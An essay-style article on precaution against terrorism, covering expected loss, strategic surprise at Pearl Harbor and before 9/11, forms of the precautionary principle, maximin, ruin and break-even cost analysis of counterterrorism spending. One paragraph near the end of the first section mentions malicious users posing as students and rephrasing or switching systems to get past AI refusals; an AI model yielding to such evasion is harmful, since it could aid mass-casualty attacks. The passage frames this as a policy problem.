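# Precaution against terrorism and other catastrophic deliberate threats

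## What sets a deliberate threat apart from an accident or a natural hazard

A deliberate threat is a danger that comes from people who choose when, where and how to cause harm. Terrorist attacks and surprise attacks by one state on another are deliberate threats, unlike earthquakes, asteroid impacts and industrial accidents. To guard against deliberate threats, governments screen airline passengers, watch and detain suspects, control dangerous materials and sometimes go to war. These measures burden the public even if nobody was ever going to attack. The question of how much precaution to take, and on how little evidence, became urgent after 11 September 2001, when hijackers from the Islamist organisation al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States.

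In *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006), the terrorism scholar Jessica Stern and the law professor Jonathan Wiener connected the debate over counterterrorism to an older one about pollution and food safety. They observed that the Bush administration defended its 2002 security strategy, which called for striking potential enemies before an attack was imminent, in nearly the same words that environmentalists use to argue for regulating uncertain hazards. Yet the right tended to favour precaution against terrorists and oppose it against pollution, while the left did the reverse. Stern and Wiener wanted both sides to judge a precaution by its consequences, using the methods that regulators already apply to health and environmental rules. Those methods need some changes first, because a terrorist differs from a pollutant in ways that make their calculations unreliable.

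### Expected loss, and dangers that react

The standard measure of a danger is its expected loss: the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Stern and Wiener give an example. If there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that would kill 500,000 people, the expected loss is 5,000 deaths a year, so a low probability is no reason by itself to ignore a threat. (They would add a "catastrophe premium", since people seem to mind many deaths at once more than the same number spread out.)

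The multiplication is easy, but the 1% is hard to estimate because large attacks are rare and the few on record can mislead. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, cites a note in which Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, described two schools of thought about al-Qaeda a week before the hijackings. One school considered the network a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months, or ten to thirteen a year. That was a defensible summary of the record, because al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans up to then. Earthquake faults are also hard to observe, but attackers deliberately hide what they are doing by recruiting in secret and spreading false stories about their plans.

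The greatest difficulty is that attackers respond to defences. When governments put concrete barriers round their embassies, for example, terrorists turned to larger explosives. Stern and Wiener place sources of risk on a range from earthquakes and asteroids, which do not react to precautions, to pathogens and terrorists, which do. Over the longer term, even law-abiding firms belong at the responsive end, since they rearrange their business around regulations.

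Attackers can respond to protection at one target by switching to another, which can reduce the number of lives the protection saves. Suppose a group is planning one attack, which would kill 1,000 people at a stadium or 800 at a railway station, and guards then make the stadium impossible to attack. The guards appear to save 1,000 lives, but they save only 200 if the group attacks the station instead. Estimates for earthquakes need no such correction, because strengthening a stadium does not make an earthquake at the station more likely.

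A terrorist can adapt to a defence before anyone builds it, whereas bacteria evolve resistance after doctors have begun to use a drug. The terrorist can read about the planned defence, work out where it will be weakest, and wait. The probability of a deliberate attack therefore depends partly on the precautions, so planners cannot settle on a probability before choosing the precautions.

### Strategic surprise

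A strategic surprise is an attack or development that a government did not prepare for and that overturns its plans. The classic study is *Pearl Harbor*, by Roberta Wohlstetter (1962), a historian at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. She asked how Japan could have surprised the US fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941 when American officials were reading top-secret Japanese codes and could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments.

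Her answer relied on two terms, signal and noise. A signal is a piece of evidence that points to an adversary's action or intention. Noise is irrelevant or contradictory evidence that points elsewhere. In 1941 some of the signals about Hawaii were lost among others that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucratic routine slowed some signals, and secrecy rules kept others from the people who needed them. Nobody at the centre had put the signals together. After the attack, people forgot the noise first, and the true signals looked obvious because everyone now knew which ones they were.

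SKMurphy's blog post *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces much of the economist Thomas Schelling's foreword to the book. Schelling thought the government had been alert but had "just expected wrong". He blamed an error in reasoning that planners make without noticing. A contingency that nobody has considered seriously looks strange, what looks strange seems improbable, and what seems improbable does not seem to need serious consideration. The result is what he called "a poverty of expectations", a preoccupation with a few dangers that are familiar but not necessarily likely.

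The United States stationed its fleet at Pearl Harbor to deter Japan, but Schelling pointed out that the fleet made the harbour worth attacking, and that Japan would have called off the attack if the fleet had not been there. A defence can therefore make the attack it is meant to prevent more likely. This is worse than displacement, where the attacker moves to another target, because the defender may have been better off doing nothing.

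Surprise also adds to the damage. According to *Intelligence management as risk management* (2010), a study of surprise attack, a victim caught unprepared cannot use its full military and other capabilities, and shock can paralyse its leaders. The two factors in the expected-loss formula, probability and harm, are therefore linked. Planners will not have prepared for an attack they think improbable, so it will do more harm if it comes.

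### The warnings before 11 September 2001

Much the same pattern preceded the September 11 attacks, sixty years after Pearl Harbor. In July 1995 the US intelligence community predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States in a National Intelligence Estimate, its most authoritative kind of joint assessment. According to the 9/11 Commission, the analysts listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable points. A six-page update in 1997 had three sentences on Osama bin Laden and did not mention al-Qaeda. The agencies produced no further estimate on terrorism before the attacks.

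*The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, is largely a list of the warnings US officials received in 2001. On 24 May alone, they were dealing with alleged plots in Yemen and Italy and a possible cell in Canada. In June and July the reports pointed mostly to Saudi Arabia, Israel and other places abroad. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, wondered whether bin Laden was bluffing to study how the United States reacted, but George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, found the reporting convincing.

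On 6 August 2001, President Bush received a briefing titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item that year on bin Laden or al-Qaeda, and the first about a possible attack in the United States. CIA analysts noted suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings, and about 70 FBI investigations that the bureau considered related to bin Laden. They also included an uncorroborated report that he wanted to hijack an aircraft to bargain for the release of prisoners. Bush later told the 9/11 Commission that he had read the item as historical. The National Security Council held no meeting about it.

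FBI field offices held clues closer to the actual plot. In July an FBI report from Arizona described possible terrorist interest in aircraft training, and in August officers arrested Zacarias Moussaoui. Nobody connected the two because, according to the 9/11 Commission, the agencies had never listed flight training as a warning sign.

Since 1941, American intelligence agencies had developed a method for guarding against surprise attack: imagine how an enemy might do it, list the signs, collect information on those signs, and prepare defences against the worst possibilities. The 9/11 Commission found that analysts had regularly applied this method to al-Qaeda's efforts to obtain chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but to little else. The Commission believed that if analysts had imagined an attack from the attacker's side, they would soon have realized that a suicide hijacking needs a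 trained pilot who is willing to die, and that flight schools were therefore worth watching.

The Commission's argument is plausible, though a little too easy. The same exercise would have produced lists of indicators for attacks involving truck bombs, boats, power grids and sports arenas, and Clarke testified that warnings of terrorist threats already numbered in the tens of thousands, probably more. The Commission shows that the right indicator could have been identified, but it is harder to show that it would have stood out from the others.

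Officials had considered suicide hijackings but dismissed them, which illustrates Schelling's point that people tend to treat unfamiliar threats as improbable. In 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration judged a "suicide hijacking operation" unlikely because it "does not offer an opportunity for dialogue". They had assumed that the hijackers would want to negotiate. Military planners proposed an exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped it because they thought it was too unrealistic and would distract from the main scenario, a war in Korea.

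### Missed threats and false alarms

Someone deciding whether to act on a warning can miss a threat, by wrongly judging a real danger to be absent or small (a false negative), or raise a false alarm, by wrongly judging a danger to be real or large (a false positive).

Suppose that one of Clarke's 20,000 warnings is real. Even if analysts correctly dismiss 99% of the false ones, about 200 remain alongside the real one. The government can act on all of them or demand stronger evidence first. But the real warning may itself rest on thin evidence, as the clues from the field offices did, so a stricter standard makes the government more likely to dismiss it too. Better evidence can reduce both false alarms and missed threats, but with the same evidence, changing the standard reduces one only by increasing the other.

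Officials do change how readily they judge something a threat, often in response to their last mistake. Stern and Wiener cite the political scientist Peter Feaver's list of eleven occasions between 1949 and 2003 on which a country's weapons programme turned out to be further advanced than American intelligence had thought. After the same agencies missed the threat of the 2001 attacks, they overstated Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002, and searchers found no such weapons after the invasion. Lord Butler's inquiry into the British intelligence said it was well known in the profession that the memory of past failures can lead analysts to overestimate next time.

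Personal incentives can lead people to warn too much or too little. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, argued that after Israel failed to foresee the 1973 war, its analysts found gloomy forecasts safer for their careers, because nobody is punished for predicting a disaster that doesn't happen. Schelling considered the opposite case, a watchman who knows that his superior will reprimand him for a needless call at night.

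The simple trade-off also leaves out how earlier warnings affect people's response to later ones. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, America had lowered its guard before Pearl Harbor because earlier signs had pointed to an attack that never came. A government that reacts to everything may therefore miss more threats as well as raise more false alarms. A patient enemy can speed this up by staging alarms, so Wolfowitz's suspicion in 2001 was reasonable to raise, even though it was wrong.

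*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, treats the analyst's problem as a choice between alerting the decision maker now and waiting for more evidence, which would leave less time to respond. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) argues from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war that military planners who count on an unmistakable warning give themselves a false sense of security.

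### Two forms of the precautionary principle

The weak form of the precautionary principle appears in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. Under it, when the environment faces serious or irreversible harm, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective measures to prevent it. The principle does not specify which measures to take, and the term "cost-effective" leaves governments considerable room to judge whether a measure is worth taking.

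In its strong form, the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof, so a regulator may restrict or ban a chemical until the manufacturer shows that it is safe. Stern and Wiener point out that proving a negative is difficult for anyone. It may be impossible for an adversary. A manufacturer can run tests that others repeat, but a hostile government that denies having weapons will sound the same whether or not it is telling the truth. If it hands some over, its enemies will suspect that it has kept more.

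### Risk and deep uncertainty

Neither form specifies how much is known about the danger. In the narrow sense, a risk is a danger for which experts can list the possible outcomes and roughly agree on the probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, they cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes. Some writers speak of prevention for "known" risks and precaution for "unknown" ones. Stern and Wiener find that distinction vague because every risk is uncertain to some degree.

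They are right that there is no sharp border, but a large enough difference of degree changes what a decision maker can do. For the attack that would kill 500,000 people, an expert who puts the yearly probability at 1% expects 5,000 deaths a year, and one who puts it at 0.001% expects five. If no evidence can settle which of them is closer, the formula will justify an enormous programme or almost none, depending on whom the government asks. An event missing from the list adds nothing to the total, however bad it would be. Officials had thought of suicide hijackings before the attack of 2001, so that event was not missing, but they had no sound way to decide how much weight to give the idea.

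### Four answers

There are four main views on what to do in this position.

- Act before there is proof, because a government that waits for certainty about an irreversible harm will act too late.
- Weigh each precaution by all its effects, including its cost and the new dangers it creates, which is Stern and Wiener's own position.
- Model the attacker's choices, and derive the probabilities from what he wants, knows and can do.
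- Prepare for surprise, and spend on limiting damage and recovering from it whatever form the attack takes. Wohlstetter ended her book close to this view: no source of intelligence will provide certainty, and plans have to work without it.

People who might use artificial intelligence to cause mass harm raise the same problem. There is no long record of such attacks from which to estimate their frequency. A user with violent aims can pose as a student or researcher and, if one system refuses, rephrase the request or try another. The company that runs the system has to decide how much risk of helping a murderer to accept in order to avoid turning away honest scientists. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, must also make this decision before seeing how people use the model, because it cannot take the copies back.

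## The case for acting before there is proof

Nobody can undo a nuclear explosion in a city, and the people planning one will hide the evidence for as long as they can. A government that waits for proof may get it only when the attack comes. President Bush made this argument in 2002, when he warned against waiting for a "smoking gun" that might turn out to be a mushroom cloud. Philosophers and economists have also made it, mostly about climate change and new technologies, and they are more careful about when it applies.

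### The security strategy of 2002

The White House set out the official version of this view in *The National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2002). It argued that the United States could rely on the threat of retaliation in the Cold War because Soviet leaders were cautious and both sides saw nuclear weapons as a last resort. The leaders of "rogue states", it said, were more willing to gamble with their people's lives, and terrorists wanted to die and had no territory to retaliate against. If the threat of retaliation doesn't deter an enemy, the defender has to stop the attack or remove the means of making it. The United States would therefore act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed", even without knowing when or where an attack would come, and the case for acting would be stronger the larger the threat.

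That last step is ordinary expected-loss reasoning, since a larger harm justifies action at a lower probability. The White House also promised to weigh the consequences and not to use force in every case, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough.

According to the journalist Ron Suskind, George Tenet briefed Vice President Dick Cheney in November 2001 on a meeting between bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists, held in Kandahar a few weeks before the September attacks. Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a bomb, the government had to "treat it as a certainty" when it decided how to respond. He added that this was not a matter of analysis or of finding a preponderance of evidence. Suskind gave this account in *The One Percent Doctrine*, a PBS NewsHour interview about his book of the same name.

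The suspicion had some basis. *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a review in the London Review of Books, recounts that one of the scientists, Mahmood, had helped found an Islamist group called UTN. A Libyan informant had told the CIA that UTN once offered Libya help with nuclear weapons. If a bomb would kill 100,000 people, a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of 1,000 lives, which is ample reason to question the scientists and trace their contacts. Treating the 1% chance as a certainty means counting all 100,000 lives, and so accepting measures a hundred times as burdensome.

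No government could do that for every threat. Faced with 300 separate threats at 1% each, it would have to respond in full to all 300 while expecting only about three to be real. As Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) observed, the Bush administration plainly did not react to every such threat as if it were certain. Cheney's rule makes most sense as advice to start on cheap responses before the analysts agree. But Suskind reports, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), that Cheney would have applied the same reasoning to Saddam Hussein's weapons, where the response was an expensive invasion.

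### The language of environmental precaution

Stern and Wiener compare the Bush administration's words with those of European environmental officials from the same year. Bush said, "If we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long." Margot Wallström, the EU's environment commissioner, said that people who smell smoke do not wait until the house is burning down. Each side also questioned the evidence for acting on the other's concern. Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister and a Green, asked the UN whether any new findings justified the risk of war. Bush had rejected the Kyoto protocol on global warming because the science was incomplete.

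Similar words do not prove that the policies are alike. The economist Olivier Godard objected that the European Commission's version of the precautionary principle requires a scientific risk assessment, proportionate measures and a readiness to revise them. Stern and Wiener accept the distinction but reply that the war in Iraq matches more aggressive versions of the principle, which have no such requirements. Godard's point about revision deserves more weight than they give it, because an invasion, unlike a ban on a chemical, cannot be reversed when better evidence arrives.

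Both camps also tried to shift the burden of proof. Environmentalists argue that the maker of a product should have to show that it is safe, because the maker profits from it and knows most about it. The point about knowledge also applies to Iraq, since Saddam Hussein knew what weapons he had and the US government did not. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, built his speech to the UN on 5 February 2003 around Iraq's duty to prove that it had disarmed. Canada's foreign minister said the speech transferred the burden of proof from the United States to Saddam Hussein. Madeleine Albright, Powell's Democratic predecessor, had agreed that the burden was on Iraq.

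Demanding proof can bring out information that only the suspect has, but only if the suspect has some way to meet the demand. Iraq had no way to meet it, because handing over weapons would have raised suspicion, and when inspectors returned in 2002 and found no weapons, American intelligence agencies were not persuaded. Counting both results against Iraq breaks an elementary rule of probability. If finding weapons would have made a hidden arsenal more likely, a competent search that found none had to make it less likely, at least a little. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, complained that the Bush administration had treated "unaccounted for" as if it meant "existing". Reversing the burden of proof would have been fair only if Iraq had been told in advance what evidence would be enough.

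### Preemptive and preventive war

A preemptive war is an attack on an enemy who is about to strike. A preventive war is an attack on an enemy who might strike at some later time, with no sign that he is about to. The 2002 strategy used the word "preemptive" but claimed a right to do both. (The regulators' terms do not line up with these: what they call precaution corresponds to preventive war, and what they call prevention to preemptive war.)

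International law has traditionally allowed only preemption. The usual standard goes back to a British raid across the American border in 1837 to destroy the steamer Caroline. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, held that such an act was legitimate only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time to deliberate. Lawyers then looked for visible evidence of an imminent attack, such as armies and navies mobilising. The White House replied that terrorists with a concealed weapon do not mobilise. A state that waits for their attack to become imminent may be too late to stop it.

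This is the strongest point in the strategy, and a UN panel on threats to peace partly conceded it in 2004. Stern and Wiener quote the panel's view that force may be justified before a threat is imminent, but that only the Security Council should authorise it. The panel reasoned that if the Council refuses, there is "by definition" time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment. That doesn't follow, because there is time only if someone will notice when it is running out, and the White House had said that no one would.

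The panel's other argument, that "Allowing one to so act is to allow all," is stronger. If every state may attack on suspicion, every state with a suspicious neighbour has a new reason to strike first. McLean, Patterson and Williams, in *Risk assessment, policy-making and the limits of knowledge*, describe the same problem from the regulator's side. Environmental precaution presupposes an authority that can hear both parties and enforce a decision, but a government that wages preventive war on its own judgement is both the regulator and one of the parties.

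### Choosing by the worst outcome

Philosophical versions of this argument start from a problem with expected value, which requires a probability when there may be no good estimate of one. The maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, does not need a probability. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and removes a possible loss of 1,000. Expected value favours the precaution when the chance of the loss is above 1%, because 1% of 1,000 is 10. Maximin favours it at any chance above zero, because a certain loss of 10 is better than a possible loss of 1,000.

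Nobody lives by such a rule, and the philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue for principles of a just society, thought it reasonable only in special conditions. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, built a "Core Precautionary Principle" on those conditions in 2006:

- The decision makers have no probabilities for the outcomes, or good reason to distrust the ones they have.
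- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.

Gardiner added that the outcomes considered must be realistic. In the example, saving 10 matters little compared with losing 1,000. If experts disagree over whether the chance is 5% or 0.05%, the official can take the precaution without deciding who is right.

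Deep uncertainty alone does not call for maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Sunstein notes in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that officials who cannot give a probability can sometimes give a range, such as 1% to 10%. If a precaution is worth its cost whenever the probability is above 1%, expected value favours it anywhere above the bottom of that range. The choice between maximin and expected value matters only when the range includes probabilities both above and below the break-even point.

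The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is best known as a critic of the precautionary principle, but he defends a narrower version for catastrophes. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he gives three grounds for guarding against the worst case: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits long after they have left office, and some dangers have no known probability. The first two are reasons to correct for human failings and take expected value seriously, and only the third goes beyond expected value. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but lists four conditions that make it attractive. Again, only some of these go beyond expected value. In two of them, the worst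 case is so bad or so likely that ordinary cost-benefit analysis may support removing it anyway. The other two are unknown probabilities and "fat tails", where extreme outcomes are more likely than usual. By 2021, in *Averting Catastrophe*, he wrote that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is disastrous enough.

### Ruin, and chances that do not return

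Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk, and four co-authors argued in 2014 that some losses do not belong in a cost-benefit calculation. They call a loss ruin if nobody can recover from it, such as the extinction of a species. A gambler who stakes everything on each bet will eventually lose everything, even at excellent odds. A small risk also adds up if a society keeps taking it. At 0.1% a year, the chance of ruin is about 10% over a century and about 63% over a thousand years. Since ruin ends all later gains, Taleb and his co-authors conclude that no gain can make up for risking it.

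They meant this for harms that could spread through a whole system, and left local harms to ordinary risk management. The argument therefore covers few terrorist threats. The attacks of 2001 were not ruin in this sense, and even a nuclear explosion in one city would not be ruin for humanity, though a pathogen that killed most people in the world might be. The arithmetic also assumes that the yearly risk never falls, but a vaccine or better security could lower it. Where every option carries some risk of ruin, the argument can at most support choosing the one with the smallest risk.

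A growing threat is a different reason to act quickly, because the defender may have only one early chance to stop it. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) describe the general economic problem, in which damage persists and people are still learning about it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a group is building a weapon that would cause a loss of 1,000. Acting now costs 10 and ends the danger. If the defender waits a year, it will know whether the weapon is real and need pay the 10 only if it is. If late action always works, waiting has an expected cost of 0.5, far below the 10 for acting now. If late action works only half the time, the expected cost of waiting rises to 25.5, because there is now a 2.5% chance of losing the 1,000. The case for acting early depends on how quickly the defender would lose the ability to stop the threat, which is easy to overlook when arguing about whether the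 threat exists.

There may also be a middle course between acting and waiting. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein recommends that regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size buy an "option" by spending something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. If spending 2 on inspectors kept late action fully effective for the year, the expected cost would fall to 2.5, which is less than the cost of acting at once. But the inspectors would have to keep the threat from growing while they investigated, and they might not be able to do that against a small hidden group.

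### When the precaution could also end in disaster

So far the precaution's only harm has been its cost. Now suppose the precaution is a raid on a laboratory, and the raid itself has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing a pathogen and causing a total loss of 1,200. If left alone, the group has a 2% chance of attacking.

| Option | Worst loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 20 |
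| Precaution with no risk of its own | 10 | 10 |
| Precaution with a one-in-a-million risk | 1,200 | about 10 |

Maximin now forbids the raid, and would even if the attack were almost certain, because the rule compares only the worst outcomes and 1,200 is more than 1,000. Expected value still favours the raid, and would until the chance of a release reached about 0.8%.

Critics often confuse two separate faults in precautionary reasoning. Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), argues that the strong principle is "literally paralyzing" because every step, including inaction, creates some risk. He is right about the form that reverses the burden of proof. The Wingspread Declaration, which scientists and environmental activists issued in 1998, put the burden on "the proponent of the activity". In the case of Iraq, that burden would have fallen on both Saddam Hussein, for the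 weapons programme the United States accused him of running, and Bush, for the war, and neither could show that his course was safe. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, has a different fault. It nearly always picks an option, but a remote possibility can decide which one.

If an outcome counts merely because it is possible, maximin cannot choose between the options. The raid could conceivably set off a nuclear war, but it could also conceivably be the only way to prevent one, so the worst outcome of every option is the end of the world. A less scrupulous official could then justify almost anything by choosing which of these possibilities to mention.

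The usual reply is Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic. This would allow the raid if one in a million counts as too remote. But if "realistic" means above a certain probability, the rule can't be applied without probabilities, and the reason for using it was that we didn't have them. Some versions instead require a plausible mechanism. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) quotes one that applies if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which an activity could lead to catastrophe. For terrorism, that might mean a known group with the intention and a workable way to get the weapon. Bin Laden's meeting with the nuclear scientists would probably qualify.

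Requiring a threat to be plausible excludes fantasies, but it will sometimes exclude the next attack too, because judgments of plausibility depend on what officials find easy to imagine, as the abandoned Pentagon exercise showed.

Expected value reasoning has a similar problem. If a loss is large enough, multiplying it by any tiny probability still gives a large number, so a sufficiently terrible scenario can justify any expense. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) prove that every theory for comparing risky options has at least one of three problems. It is reckless, risking great gains for an enormous payoff at arbitrarily long odds; it is timid, giving up arbitrarily great gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk; or it allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. The possibility of absurd results in extreme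 cases is therefore no stronger an objection to precaution than to its rivals.

Proportionality is another common reply. McLean and colleagues list it as a feature of the precautionary principle in environmental policy, meaning that a measure's cost should not be out of proportion to its likely benefit and that policy should not aim for zero risk. This rules out the one percent doctrine taken literally. It also brings the principle very close to cost-benefit analysis, because judging the likely benefit requires at least a rough probability. Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* criticizes versions without this safeguard, which demand caution even where standard cost-benefit analysis recommends against it.

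Gardiner's conditions work better here than either reply. They hold for the harmless precaution but fail for the dangerous raid, because doing nothing, the option that maximin selects, could itself end in a loss of 1,000, which nobody can accept. The principle then doesn't apply, and the official has to decide in some other way. This is a real limit, but it is better than confidently recommending the wrong choice. By the same test, Gardiner's principle would have supported guarding nuclear material after 2001 but not invading Iraq, since the war was expensive and could have had intolerable outcomes of its own.

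*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single formula captures precaution. In navigation, for example, people rely on a range of precautionary practices that cannot be ranked from weak to strong. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (2023), defend a specific formula, but as a political principle rather than a moral one. They ground it in the wish of modern societies to avoid what they find morally unacceptable. This helps with setting the threshold for precaution, because a public can decide for itself which risks are unacceptable, but it helps less when the precaution falls on people outside that public, as preventive war does.

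### Whether the principle contradicts itself

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent when stated precisely. Suppose two policies have the same one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Otherwise, each brings a benefit of either 100 or 50, and the first policy is more likely to bring 100. Peterson's version of the principle compares policies by their chance of catastrophe, and it treats these two as equally good because their chances are equal. But a very modest rule of rational choice favours the first policy, because it makes the better outcome more likely and is otherwise the same, so nobody can follow both rules.

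Boyer-Kassem objected that Peterson's proof requires people to be able to say which of two events is more likely and which of two outcomes is better, when the precautionary principle's most important uses are in cases where they cannot. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, has since derived the contradiction without either assumption, so deep uncertainty does not defend the principle against it.

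A defender can escape the example more easily by giving up the clause about ties, comparing policies first by their chance of catastrophe and using the ordinary benefits to decide between equals. Stewart allows that a defender might not accept the clause, and proves a second result for a version without it. That result uses a weakened "Archimedean" condition. In decision theory, such conditions require, roughly, that no outcome is so bad that a slight rise in its chance could never be worth accepting. Anyone persuaded by the ruin argument will deny this, so the second result mostly restates the disagreement rather than settling it. But denying the condition leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, on which the smallest reduction in the chance of catastrophe would be worth any sacrifice short of a catastrophe.

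### Caution by degrees

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) offers a rule that is more cautious than expected value but less sensitive than maximin to very unlikely outcomes. It gives bad outcomes more than their usual weight and still counts the good ones. In her simplest illustration, a cautious person squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. If the chance of losing 1,000 is 0.5%, the 99.5% chance of avoiding the loss is squared to about 99%, which leaves the loss a weight of about 1%. The precaution that costs 10 therefore breaks even when the chance of the loss is about 0.5%, instead of 1%. Adding the one-in-a-million risk of losing 1,200 makes almost no difference.

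Buchak argues that governments should be cautious because they choose on behalf of people whose attitudes to risk they do not know. They should presume that those people are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She had future generations and the climate in mind, but a catastrophic attack is similar in that it is a single gamble with a very wide gap between the outcomes. It is less clear whom the presumption favours, because governments also do not know the attitudes to risk of the people harmed by precautions, such as suspects in detention or civilians bombed in a preventive war.

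This rule still needs probabilities. In a later paper, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak distinguishes it from a second kind of caution, in which people who cannot settle on an exact probability decide as if the truth were unfavourable. If experts put the chance of the attack somewhere between 0.1% and 2%, a pessimistic official uses the 2%, expects a loss of 20 and accepts a loss of 10 to take the precaution. To be consistent, the official must be equally pessimistic about the precaution. If the experts can say only that the raid has at most a 1% chance of ending in disaster, the official has to use the 1%. The raid's expected loss is then almost 22, so the cautious choice is to leave the laboratory alone.

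## The case for weighing precautions by their costs and side effects

The official who left the laboratory alone at least compared two dangers, the group's attack and an accident during a raid. Stern and Wiener think every decision about a precaution should start with such a comparison. They call their method full portfolio analysis, because the analyst asks how a precaution affects the whole collection of risks people face, including risks nobody had in mind when proposing it.

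### Four entries in the account

On one side the analyst puts the reduction in the target risk, which is the danger that prompted the precaution, and any ancillary benefits, which are good effects that nobody was aiming at. On the other side go the costs and any countervailing risks, which are dangers that the precaution creates or makes worse. The precaution is worth taking if

reduction in target risk + ancillary benefits > costs + increase in countervailing risks

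Airport screening makes a bomb on an aircraft less likely, but it costs money for staff and machines. Stern and Wiener suggest that it may also save lives on the roads, because people who feel safer about flying will drive less, and driving is more dangerous. But if the queues are long, people will drive more, so the net effect on road deaths may depend on the length of the queues. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart, in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), cite an estimate that airport delays lead to 500 or more extra road deaths a year in the United States.

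The expected-loss formula applies to the target risk. In Stern and Wiener's example, the expected loss is 5,000 deaths a year, so a precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would save an average of 500 lives a year. Their catastrophe premium gives extra weight to deaths that happen all at once. Americans seemed more upset by the 3,000 deaths of 11 September than by some 40,000 deaths in road accidents. Stern and Wiener infer that a 1% chance of losing 500,000 people together may be worse than 5,000 separate deaths, or perhaps even than 50,000.

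The premium could be anywhere from just above one to ten or more, so its value will decide many cases by itself, yet they give no method for setting it. They also base the premium on dread, the same reaction they blame elsewhere for pushing governments into hasty precautions. A better basis would be harm that grows faster than the death toll, as when an attack kills so many doctors and officials that a city cannot care for its survivors.

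Much of the dispute over invading Iraq was about whether it had weapons of mass destruction. Stern and Wiener argue that a real threat is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify action. Even if the threat is real, a precaution may do little about it or may cause something worse. If Saddam Hussein had possessed the weapons and been willing to share them, the invasion would have been more dangerous, because the months of preparation and the chaos afterwards gave people time to move them into terrorists' hands. A government also need not know that the threat is real, because the expected loss from an uncertain threat can be large. Stern and Wiener agree on this with those who would act before there is proof, but they also count the harm that acting might do.

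### The break-even probability

All of this seems to require a probability that nobody has. One way round the difficulty is to calculate how high the probability would have to be. Let *p* be the yearly probability of an attack without the precaution, *L* the loss it would cause, and *r* the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes. The benefit is then *p* × *r* × *L* a year. If the precaution costs *C* a year, it pays for itself when

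*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

The figure on the right is the break-even probability. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk of an attack that would cause $100 billion in damage. Dividing the $1 billion cost by $50 billion, half the damage, gives 2%. An official who is confident that the chance of an attack without the measure is above 2% a year should adopt it, and doesn't need to know whether the chance is 5% or 25%.

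Harmful side effects raise the break-even probability. If the same measure also does $500 million of harm a year, the figure rises to 3%. If it does no such harm but half of the attackers it stops do equal damage elsewhere, it removes only a quarter of the risk, and the figure is 4%. If a measure provokes as much violence as it prevents, *r* is zero and no probability is high enough to justify it.

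### What homeland security would have had to prevent

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, applied this reasoning to the increase in US spending on domestic counterterrorism after 2001, which they put at $75 billion a year. They left out the overseas wars, the time passengers lose in queues and the loss of privacy. They assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public already removed 45% of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 50%. For each kind of attack, they then calculated how many would have to occur each year without any security measures for the benefits of the new spending to match its cost.

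| Kind of attack | Assumed loss per attack | Attacks a year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting at Fort Hood, Texas (2009) | $100 million | 1,500 |
| Boston Marathon bombing (2013) | $500 million | 300 |
| London transport bombings (2005) | $5 billion | 30 |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.75 |
| Nuclear explosion at a port | $1 trillion | 0.15 |
| Nuclear explosion at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | 0.03 |

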